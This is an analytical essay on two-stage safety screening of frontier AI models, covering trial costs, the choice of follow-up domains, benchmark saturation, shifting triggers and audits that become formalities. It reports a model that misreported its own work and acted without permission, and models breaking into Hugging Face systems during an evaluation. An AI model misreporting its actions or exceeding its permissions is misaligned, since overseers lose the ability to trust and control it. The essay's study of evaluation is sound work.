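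Models also improved faster than the researchers could publish. METR counted four launches of new frontier models during the trial, and participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then METR had published measurements of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

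The trial was more useful as a check on cheaper tests. The models had done very well on biology benchmarks, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, however, the models did not give beginners a large advantage in the laboratory. The trial could not show which model was most dangerous, because participants could switch between them.

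For this reason, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to interpret the benchmarks that developers run on every release. At the same price per trial, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million per domain, while separate trials for 17 flagged models would cost about $32 million. The formula also changes when models share a trial, because most of the cost is fixed and adding a model costs little. A first stage would then save almost nothing on the trials, though it could help researchers choose which models to include.

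The proposal leaves some risk because a developer may release a model months before the next trial. METR considers this risk tolerable if the developer can still tighten the safeguards after release and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. This does not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take the weights back.

### Release schedules

In guidance published in April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. When a model may be near a capability threshold, testing whether it can overcome a particular obstacle takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results raise new questions or developers have to consult more experts. The Forum says that full simulations of a threat, including uplift studies, may not be feasible for every model, and suggests running them periodically to assess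 the overall risk.

To fit this work into a release schedule, developers need to know early which models will require it. The Forum describes developers who set a compute threshold below which a model normally skips the fuller assessment. For other planned training runs, research and assessment teams consider whether:

- the model will be a major launch in the company's most capable series
- it uses significantly better algorithms or a new architecture
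- it will handle other kinds of input, such as images
- the company expects it to need much more compute

Developers can answer these questions with almost no resources, months before there is a model to test. The answers are only forecasts, but they give evaluators time to hire specialists and prepare materials. The Forum also suggests starting with part of a large benchmark and running the rest only if the early results come close to a level of concern.

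Evaluators often have less time than the Forum recommends. Axios reported in July 2026 that some outside testers had only days instead of weeks to study a model, and that many had to share a connection that limited how often they could query it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said such problems arise because testing is voluntary, so evaluators must "stay on [the] good side" of the companies they assess.

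Companies are reluctant to wait because delay can cost far more than the tests. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a week. Holding it back for an eight-week trial would postpone $80 million of revenue, about 42 times the price of the trial by Hong and colleagues. For a commercial developer, the greatest benefit of screening may be that cleared models can go on sale sooner. The Forum mentions that developers could shorten the wait for flagged models by putting safeguards in place for the worst plausible result and finishing the assessment during a limited release.

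### Specialists and dangerous by-products

METR considers money a smaller barrier to laboratory trials than finding people who can organise them well. It expects that studying whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons will be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to measure success at something nobody has done before. A full test for nuclear weapons would also need specialists with security clearances, and a larger budget can't quickly increase their number.

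Testing can also create versions of a model that the developer then has to protect. The Frontier Model Forum describes test versions that rarely refuse requests, some of them trained further in the dangerous ability. These would be more useful to a thief than the version sold to the public. Fully testing every model would mean making and guarding many more of these versions.

The test itself can cause harm, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hong and colleagues made their trial safer by using a harmless virus and unrelated materials for different tasks, but this made it less realistic, since nobody had to carry out a single project from start to finish.

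### The case for testing every model in every domain

All of these costs have to be weighed against the harm from dangerous models that the first stage clears. In the example, testing all 40 models would find 1.6 dangerous ones on average, and the two-stage screen would find 1.52. The difference is 0.08 per batch, or one more dangerous model for every 12 or 13 batches. The screen saves $45.2 million per batch, so finding each additional dangerous model through full testing would cost:

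$45.2 million / 0.08 = $565 million

That is a lot to spend on tests, but less than the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. A dangerous model might be released without causing a disaster. But if the disaster would do $100 billion in damage, full testing is worth its price as long as finding the model lowers the chance of that disaster by more than about 0.6 percentage points. On these figures, a society worried about very large harms could reasonably test everything. A company might not, because it pays for the tests and delays but would bear only part of the damage.

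The best reply is that the savings could do more good if spent on the 17 flagged models. Each would get about $2.7 million more, more than doubling the follow-up budget. If this raised the follow-up's sensitivity from 0.80 to just over 0.84, the screen would find as many dangerous models as full testing at 0.80. Better elicitation or a larger trial might achieve that, especially since Hong and colleagues' trial was so insensitive. Full testing would also raise 2.3 more false alarms per batch, each of which could delay a harmless product.

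This reply is weaker if the first stage consistently misses one type of model, such as specialised biology models. Evaluators can fix much of this by running automated tests in every listed domain on every model, as OpenAI does, and reserving expert work and laboratory studies for models with worrying results. At $10,000 per domain for each model, automated tests of all 40 models in four domains would cost $1.6 million, less than 4% of what the screen saves.

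Even full testing covers only the domains on the list. If the list includes the right domain half the time, testing all 40 models finds only 0.04 more dangerous models per batch than the screen does, and the cost of finding each additional one doubles to $1.13 billion. Some of that money would be better spent working out which domains are missing.

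## Choosing follow-up domains when no threat is specified

Finding the missing domains is the hardest part of a screen that relies on a broad research proxy. The trigger shows that a model is good at research, but evaluators still have to decide what to test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes the usual process, in which evaluators identify the decision that the test should inform, describe a threat, work out which abilities it requires, and choose the level at which those abilities become dangerous. Its running example is whether software developers with no security expertise could use a model to attack critical infrastructure. An evaluator who cannot describe a threat cannot get past the second step.

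A single research score offers little guidance, because models are uneven even within one field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents were speeding up AI research. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These two rates average 52%, so an evaluator who saw only the average could not distinguish a model with these rates from one that succeeded at 52% of each kind of task.

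Some of the gap may come from which tasks researchers chose to hand over. But both kinds of task are part of AI research at one company, and there is no reason to expect smaller gaps between fields such as chemistry and cryptography.

### Fixed lists

The most common solution is to test the same domains every time, no matter what met the trigger. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Nine of the twelve monitor two to four domains, typically some combination of cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

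A list lets evaluators prepare tests and recruit specialists in advance, and it makes results comparable across models. But evaluators may miss dangers that are not on it, and most companies do not explain their omissions. Cohere, however, says it excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication because it considers research on them methodologically immature. OpenAI similarly requires a danger to be measurable before tracking it. Both rules favour dangers that are easy to test for and can leave out large ones that are hard to measure.

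The companies did worst at looking for dangers outside their lists, with all twelve scoring between 0 and 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but Stelling and colleagues found no company that committed to a process for discovering new categories of risk. The same researchers gave OpenAI 63% for its coverage of known risks, so strict marking does not explain the low scores.

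The scores measure only written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, but Stelling and colleagues did not count research papers, because a company may have abandoned a practice that its framework doesn't mention. They also finished before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so probably before Microsoft's revision that month.

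### Red-teaming and horizon scanning

Microsoft now lists several ways of looking for new risks. In open-ended red-teaming, testers explore a model without a set task and report anything that looks dangerous. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. Microsoft also reviews research literature, talks to outside experts and monitors incidents. When it identifies a new risk, it assesses how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk threatens national security or public safety on a large scale, Microsoft handles it under the framework; otherwise, it uses its general AI governance programme.

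None of this work depends on whether a model is flagged. Microsoft does not commit to extra open-ended testing of a flagged model, so the follow-up assessment could end before anyone had looked for the missing domain. Microsoft could close this gap by requiring a minimum amount of open-ended testing for every flagged model before release.

That minimum would have to be large. Suppose a tester with the right background has a 2% chance each day of noticing a particular dangerous ability, a tester from another field has no chance, and the danger is equally likely to lie in any of ten fields. If evaluators spend 50 days on one field, they have a 64% chance of success if they picked the right field, or 6.4% overall. Spending five days on each of the ten fields gives them a 9.6% chance. The broad search does better because each extra day in the same field adds less than the one before, but it still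 usually fails. To have a 64% chance whichever field is dangerous, the evaluators would need 500 days.

### The European process for unlisted risks

According to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must follow a structured process to identify the systemic risks of their particular model, then write scenarios for each one. They must always include the four risks the Code specifies, and an appendix also describes general types and sources of risk to consider. For each risk they find, they gather background information, test the model, estimate the risk and monitor the model after release. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers go through this process for every major deployment decision and repeat it until all the identified risks are acceptable.

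A signatory whose model made an unusual leap in one science would therefore have to consider the consequences before releasing the model in Europe. The signatory must also send a report to the EU's AI Office before release, and officials there can ask why a domain is missing from it.

However, a structured process can still end with the same four risks. The developer's own staff carry it out, and they have an incentive to keep the list short because every added risk requires more scenarios, tests and monitoring. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the Code generally expects signatories to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. But for finding unlisted risks, the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave suggest there is hardly a state of the art that signatories could be held to.

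### Following the model's strengths

Another approach is to look at where the model is unusually good and ask which dangers depend on those skills. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to draw up such a profile. For each skill, they compare the model with people:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

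They illustrate this with two Google models and two benchmarks. On the AIME mathematics competition, the human average is 6.24 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its z-score is 1.99.

| Skill | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.99 | 2.29 | +0.30 |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | −1.02 | 0.47 | +1.49 |

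Evaluators would look at dangers that depend on mathematics if they went by the newer model's greatest strength, and at dangers that depend on visual reasoning if they went by its greatest improvement. The improvement is probably the better guide if they thoroughly tested the older model, because it shows what has changed since. But a saturated benchmark can conceal an improvement. For example, even a perfect AIME score would give a z-score of only 2.5.

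Morris and colleagues suggest capping z-scores at a value such as 3 so that a few extreme results do not dominate the overall picture. That makes sense for a summary, but evaluators choosing domains should keep the uncapped scores, because they are looking for extreme results.

Morris and colleagues also argue that a rise in a model's general ability makes dangerous peaks more likely, but that anyone who tracks only general ability could be surprised by a peak in one skill. A developer could therefore use the general level to decide when to run follow-up tests and the profile to choose their domains. The paper is theoretical, however, and the two-benchmark example does not show that a profile predicts danger.

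A profile can also mislead if evaluators do not draw out the model's full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An evaluator who relied on the first result would have recorded the model as weak in this area and might have left cyberattacks out of the follow-up.

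It is also hard to choose which skills to measure. Morris and colleagues mention a US database with 232 work activities and a European one with about 14,000 skills. A longer list is less likely to miss a skill at which a model is dangerously strong, but it costs more to test. Both databases describe human work, so they may leave out abilities that people do not have.

### Working backward from shared bottlenecks

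Evaluators can also start from the obstacles that many dangerous projects share. Someone developing a new physical weapon generally has to design, make and test it. A model that removes one of these obstacles could help with many different weapons, including some that nobody has thought of. Evaluators can therefore test whether a model helps with each stage without specifying a weapon. Microsoft instead uses such obstacles to rule out known threats.

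The most important bottleneck is the one that stops most people. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of succeeding at design, 10% at synthesis (making the product) and 50% at testing. If these chances are independent, the project has a 2.5% chance of success. A model that raises the chance at design to 90% raises the total to only 4.5%, while a less impressive model that raises the chance at synthesis to 50% raises the total to 12.5%. A high score on design questions could therefore matter less than modest help in the laboratory.

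This method has two weaknesses. It will probably raise many false alarms, because skills such as planning an experiment are useful in almost all research, and a strong general model can pass many of the tests without being especially dangerous. It can also miss a model that finds a way around the bottleneck, such as a new route that doesn't need synthesis in the usual sense. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a stand-in task is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the stand-in.

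### Asking experts

Specialists can combine all this information and suggest domains that no list contains. But in an ordinary meeting, the most senior or most confident person may sway everyone else. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that confident people are, on average, no more accurate than others. Structured protocols are meant to reduce such effects. In Delphi, one of the oldest, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. IDEA, a newer variant, stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

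The *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to pick out emerging issues in biological engineering. Evaluators could adapt the procedure to a flagged model as follows:

1. Each expert studies the model's results and submits domains that might need testing.
2. Each expert privately estimates the chance that the model makes serious harm possible in each domain, giving a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate.
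3. The group discusses the reasons for its differences. Nobody has to agree, and the estimates remain anonymous.
4. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
5. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them, and ranks the domains.

The final average can hide useful disagreement. Suppose six experts all give one domain a 15% chance of serious harm. For another domain, five say 2% and the sixth says 80%. Both averages are 15%, but the sixth expert may know something the others don't. If discussion does not resolve the difference, evaluators should investigate it before dropping the domain. Such disagreement matters more here than in most forecasting because the purpose of the screening is to find dangers that most people have overlooked.

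There is some evidence that the IDEA protocol works. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by researchers who helped to develop IDEA, reports that experts using it have accurately predicted which scientific findings would replicate. The *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* adds that discussion improves the accuracy of Delphi-style forecasts and that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. The usual alternative is weak. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) notes that natural resource managers often rely on expert judgements collected by informal and largely untested methods.

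But researchers can check predictions about a replication study against its result and learn whose judgement to trust. They cannot do this with predictions about a weapon that does not exist. Suppose experts give each of 20 domains a 1% chance of disaster within a year, when the true figure is 5%. If the domains are independent, there is a 36% chance that no disaster happens in any of them, in which case the experts would appear to have been right.

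Experts can also be badly wrong about events that researchers can observe, as they were about the laboratory trial with 153 novices. For choosing domains, exact estimates matter less than ranking the domains in roughly the right order. An expert panel is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding that a model is safe.

### An example from materials science

Suppose a new model meets the trigger because its materials science score has jumped while its other scores have barely changed, and nobody knows of a specific threat. Evaluators would choose different domains to test depending on which method they used.

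| Method | Domains it would probably select | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks | Ignores what changed |
| Open-ended red-teaming | Whatever the testers recognise as dangerous | Needs testers who know materials science |
| European process | The four specified risks, plus any the developer identifies | The developer may add none |
| Model's strengths | Nuclear and conventional weapons, electronics, surveillance | May be too broad |
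| Shared bottlenecks | Any weapons work limited by the difficulty of making or testing materials | Misses new routes |
| Expert panel | A ranked mixture of the above, perhaps with an unexpected addition | Nobody can check the ranking |

To see how much the choice matters, suppose the evaluators can afford to test four domains. A panel has estimated where the danger would lie if the model were dangerous:

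| Domain | Chance |
|---|---|
| Conventional weapons | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Chemical weapons | 15% |
| Surveillance | 10% |
| Electronics | 10% |
| Biological weapons | 5% |
| Cyberattacks | 5% |
| Something else | 10% |

The fixed list has a coverage of 45%, and the four most likely named domains would raise it to 70%. With the test accuracies from the earlier example of 40 models, the whole screen's sensitivity would rise from 34% to 53%. With the fixed list, even perfect tests would raise sensitivity to only 45%.

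Dropping the fixed list would still be unwise, because the panel may be wrong and automated tests for familiar dangers cost relatively little. Keeping all four listed domains and adding conventional weapons and surveillance would bring coverage to 80%. Testing any number of named domains would still leave the last 10% uncovered.

### Barnett and Thiergart's objection

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers who call a model safe because it did badly on their tests are assuming that they considered every relevant way it could cause harm. They call this the assumption of comprehensive threat modelling. An AI model may have learned from a very different mixture of material than any person has, which makes its abilities hard to foresee. They give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might notice biological threats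 that people miss.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, and have outside experts review the justifications. They say development should stop if a developer cannot justify them. They think many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so their rule could stop most work on advanced models.

They concede part of the case for testing. To prevent misuse, evaluators only have to find the threats that malicious users could find. Evaluators also see the model before malicious users do, can use versions without safety training, and can ask the model to suggest threats. If they find a dangerous ability before release, it does not matter that the ability appeared without warning. This reasoning does not apply to an AI system that acts on its own, because it might notice an opportunity that no human would.

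Even for misuse, evaluators would have to be better than the attackers. That is plausible against amateurs, but much less so against a state with its own laboratories. Attackers also have more time, since a few dozen evaluators may have weeks with a model that millions of people will later use for months. If anyone can download the model's weights, evaluators lose most of their other advantages.

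A different reply is that tests can be useful without proving safety. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites Barnett's work and accepts that evaluations give only partial evidence. It proposes feeding their results into a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities that people update as evidence arrives. A negative result lowers the estimated risk without reducing it to zero.

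In the example of 40 models, about 11% of the flagged models are dangerous. If the follow-up always covers the right domain, only 2.7% of the models it clears are dangerous. If it covers the right domain only half the time, 7.7% are. A clean report from such a follow-up is therefore weak evidence of safety, and developers should not treat it as proof. But the follow-up still finds some dangerous models, so incomplete coverage is no reason to skip it.

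This reply answers the objection to testing but not the objection to relying on tests. Calculating the remaining risk requires an estimate of coverage, which depends on how many threats nobody has thought of. Developers could at least adopt the less drastic half of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal. Each report on a flagged model could list the domains evaluators considered, which ones they tested and why they left out the rest.

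### Monitoring how people use the model

Monitoring does not require evaluators to choose a domain first, so a developer can use it to look for anything that people do with a flagged model but could not do with its predecessor. Microsoft may first release a model with new or advanced abilities to a group of trusted users, and is developing ways to study models in use while protecting privacy.

Trusted users are unlikely to be building weapons, but their reports can still reveal a domain that evaluators have missed. If materials scientists report that the new model solves problems that had stumped them for years, evaluators can examine materials science next. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's benchmark profile with users' experience of it. A large difference may mean that the benchmarks leave out tasks that matter in the real world.

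Catching an actual attacker is much harder. Suppose people have 50 million conversations with a model each week, and five are about a new weapon. Software that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 10,000 would produce about 5,000 false alarms a week, or 1,000 for each dangerous conversation. Its designers would also need some idea of what to look for. Research on a weapon that nobody has described may look like ordinary chemistry or engineering, and a careful user could divide the work among several accounts.

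Monitoring also can only record uses that have already happened. A limited release reduces the danger because fewer people have access and the developer can still withdraw the model. But it does not protect against the developer's own staff, or against a model that acts without instructions, unless the developer also monitors internal use.

### The danger of describing new weapons

Every method except monitoring requires someone to think of new ways to cause harm, and usually to write them down. A description detailed enough to test may also be detailed enough to help an attacker. Barnett and Thiergart therefore propose that developers publish their assumptions only where this would not alert malicious people to new threats. Microsoft similarly says it limits what it publishes to avoid spreading dangerous information.

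Even a confidential process creates sensitive documents. The European process produces a scenario for each risk, and in an IDEA discussion, experts share their ideas with the whole group. If evaluators ask a model for suggestions, the transcript could be more dangerous than anything the experts wrote. A list of rejected ideas also needs protection, since evaluators may have rejected some only because the current model could not carry them out.

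Evaluators can limit the danger by being no more specific than their decision requires. A panel choosing domains can compare "conventional weapons" with "surveillance" without discussing a design. Evaluators can often test the model on a harmless task that involves the same bottleneck as the dangerous one. Only a few specialists with suitable clearance need to see the cases that require more detail.

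However, keeping the list of domains secret makes it harder to check, because fewer people can notice what is missing. A developer could publish how it chose the domains, which broad domains it chose and how many it considered, and show the rest to an outside reviewer in confidence. The reviewer should propose domains before seeing the developer's list, because people who start from an existing list tend to think of variations on it.

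## When screening becomes a formality

Choosing the right domains achieves nothing if the developer would do the same thing whatever the tests showed. A two-stage screen can keep producing scores and reports long after it has stopped affecting decisions. This can happen in four ways, each leaving different evidence.

| How the screen fails | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Every new frontier model meets the trigger | The developer flags all its leading models and treats them alike |
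| The developer moves the trigger as models approach it | The old rule would have flagged a model that the new rule clears |
| The follow-up always ends in clearance | A long run of clean reports, even for models known to be dangerous |
| A finding changes no decision | Release dates, safeguards and access stay as they were planned before the test |

### Benchmarks that stop sorting

General benchmarks can go from nearly impossible for AI models to nearly solved in about a year. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, but frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A trigger at 80% would have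 flagged Astra on the adapted setup but not on the standard one.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, lasted slightly longer. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

These are not isolated cases. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used text benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. Among those less than two years old, the share was already 42.9%. To measure saturation, they compare the gap between the best score (s₁) and the fifth best (s₅) with SE, the uncertainty in that gap:

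R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index close to 1 means the benchmark does not distinguish between the leading models, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or above as high. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 85%, the index is 0.79 for a benchmark with 400 questions but 0.32 for one with 10,000.

The share of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on how one calculates the uncertainty. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its number of questions. With the full number, the index of the 400-question benchmark falls from 0.79 to 0.01. When they recalculated using full numbers, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% kept the same saturation category. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate than about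 how many have.

Keeping the questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula favours them. Expert-written benchmarks also resisted saturation fairly well, and Akhtar and colleagues cited the ARC-AGI series as an example that had stayed unsaturated. Nine months later, Astra had its perfect score on the adapted setup of the newest version.

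### Fixed, relative and renewed triggers

A developer can respond to rising scores by keeping the trigger fixed, defining it relative to the best existing model, or raising it regularly. In a hypothetical example, three companies' models each gain 15 points a year on the same scale. The fixed trigger stays at 45, the relative trigger flags only the best model, and the renewed trigger starts at 45 and rises by 15 points a year.

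| Year | Leader | Follower | Small model | Fixed trigger flags | Relative trigger flags | Renewed trigger flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 20 | Leader | Leader | Leader |
| 2 | 65 | 55 | 35 | Leader and follower | Leader | Leader |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 50 | All three | Leader | Leader |

By year 3, the fixed trigger no longer separates models that need further testing from those that don't. The relative and renewed triggers still do, but they miss a trailing model that is now more capable than the leading model of year 2. If that earlier leader was dangerous, the trailing model may be too, but nobody will check. A renewed trigger that keeps pace with the field therefore has the same flaw as a relative one.

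Developers can replace a benchmark without raising the trigger. When a benchmark is saturated, or no longer satisfies a condition such as Microsoft's 70% rule, evaluators can run older models on its replacement. If the weakest model that met the old trigger scores 12% on the new benchmark, 12% is roughly the equivalent trigger. The new benchmark will distinguish between strong models again, but the trigger will still flag all of them. To start clearing some of them, the developer has to raise the trigger. It would have a good reason to do so if thorough follow-ups had found no danger in models just above the old trigger.

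A trigger that every frontier model meets can still be useful, because most models are not frontier models. Suppose five of 40 models are at the frontier and the trigger flags only those five. At the prices assumed earlier, the screen would cost $10.8 million, compared with $80 million for testing all 40 fully. This is a good reason to use the trigger in an industry-wide law that needs some way to spare small developers from full testing. The reason is weaker for a company that trains only leading models, or one that would never have considered full tests for its small ones. Such a company might as well run the follow-up tests routinely on every new frontier model. That would cost slightly less, by the break-even condition, and the company would no longer be presenting the first stage as a real decision.

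### Moving the trigger

Companies have good reasons to revise their rules, since early ones were partly guesses, but it is hard to tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or avoids an obligation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares two versions of the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such teams and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Its promise to notify law enforcement immediately had also become a statement that it may do so. These changes affect what happens after a model raises concern, not the trigger, but they show that changing a few words can remove an obligation.

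People also disagree about whether a change was justified. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this seemed a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether the company was just chasing revenue. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable to deal with persuasion through the terms of service, partly because it is hard to test before release.

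It helps when a company publishes its reasons for changing a rule, as Anthropic did for the triggers it dropped in 2026, but a company can find respectable reasons for almost any change. It is more informative to apply the old and new rules to the same models and see which models change status. If a revision clears only the model the company is about to release, outsiders should be suspicious. They should be less suspicious if the revision came before anybody knew that model's scores, or if it also flags models the old rule had cleared.

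### Clearance every time

A run of clean reports can mean that the models are safe or that the follow-up is too lenient. In the running example of 40 models, the follow-up clears about 82% of flagged models, so ten clearances in a row would happen about 14% of the time, and twenty in a row about 2%. Even if none of the models were dangerous, a follow-up that wrongly flags one harmless model in ten would clear twenty in a row only 12% of the time. A developer that never gets even a false alarm should therefore ask whether its follow-up can produce a positive result.

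It could find out by including a model that it knows is dangerous, such as a version trained to help with a listed threat, without telling the evaluators which one it is. This works only for known dangers, because nobody can deliberately plant an ability they haven't thought of.

Research on auditing suggests how a follow-up could become lenient without anyone intending it. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often examine an organisation's systems of control more than the work itself. The organisation learns to keep those systems in order for the auditor, and the audit then reassures people whether or not the work is good. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power reviews criticisms of this argument and responds with a model of how keeping an audit trail shapes an organisation. But in *Modelling the microfoundations of the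 audit society* (2019), he concludes that auditing is not inherently harmful and may add value.

In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show it was safe to fly, had assumed from the start that it was safe. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed the hazard. Evaluators who have already cleared several similar models could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

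AI companies' auditing commitments already tend to focus on procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised internal audits to check that it was following its own policy, but it could follow the policy perfectly even if the policy failed to control the risk. Seven of the twelve companies studied scored zero for internal auditing.

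### Whether findings change decisions

Test results did change some important decisions in autumn 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it in late September, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was not always honest about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zeff calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

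Anthropic paused general releases because the classifiers it uses to block misuse were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Despite that headline, the six-week delay seems to have applied to training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (quoted by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). No incident prompted the delay.

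These decisions were expensive, so not all AI testing is a formality. But they are weaker evidence for screening with a broad measure of research ability. Tests of behaviour stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic held back its models because of the state of its safeguards. OpenAI found Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, but in a domain it had named in advance, and the finding changed the conditions of the release without preventing it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists some of those conditions, including an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A high general research score did not lead evaluators to discover a danger outside the usual list in any of these cases.

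The public record is also one-sided. Companies tend to announce delays that make them look responsible, but nobody publishes a list of worrying results that made no difference. To measure how often results change decisions, a developer would have to write down its planned release date, safeguards and access rules before each follow-up test, then compare them with what it did afterwards. If the plans never changed, whatever the tests found, the tests were not influencing decisions.

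### Whether to agree on consequences in advance

If a follow-up test gives an unclear result a week before a launch, and nobody has decided what should happen in that case, anyone who wants a delay has to make the case from scratch against colleagues who have spent months preparing the launch. Unless they succeed, the launch goes ahead. Evaluators who expect this may start to read doubtful evidence generously. Agreeing on consequences beforehand removes some of that pressure, because evaluators no longer have to win an argument about what should follow from their finding.

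Most frameworks leave that argument open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" even for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Vague wording may also reduce a company's legal risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a promise to consider a step is harder to violate than a promise to take it.

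The opposing argument is that a high research score is far too vague a signal to justify restrictions. The same abilities that might help with an unknown weapon also help with medicine and clean energy. In the running example, 15.2 of the 17.1 flagged models are harmless, so blocking every flagged model would hold back eight harmless ones for each dangerous one. It would also be unclear what to restrict. Refusing advanced chemistry questions over a weapon nobody can describe would mostly inconvenience chemists. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls moving from biology to AI in the hope of speeding up medical research. Amodei favours slowing AI development but cites AI's great benefits among the reasons not to stop it.

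Harsh consequences for reaching a threshold can also encourage developers to clear their models. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund were at first unhappy that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but they came to see the change more favourably because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise one won't fulfil.

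Vague signals are a good reason not to restrict models at the trigger, but developers can still agree to consequences that grow with the evidence. A developer whose model meets the trigger could be required to finish the follow-up before general release, within perhaps eight weeks. If the result was still unclear by then, the developer could release the model only to verified researchers, which would let much of the useful science begin. Stronger restrictions would require the follow-up to find a specific danger. A positive first-stage result would then delay general release without ruling it out, so the developer would have less reason to avoid such a result.

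Amodei would go further and have government enforce some consequences. According to CyberScoop, Amodei would rather block the training and release of models that lack matching safeguards than limit the computing power available for AI research, because a block rewards companies for making their models safer. New legislation could let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is necessary. The company with the most to lose would then no longer make that decision, though the centre would still need a rule for unclear results.

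### Testing some of the cleared models

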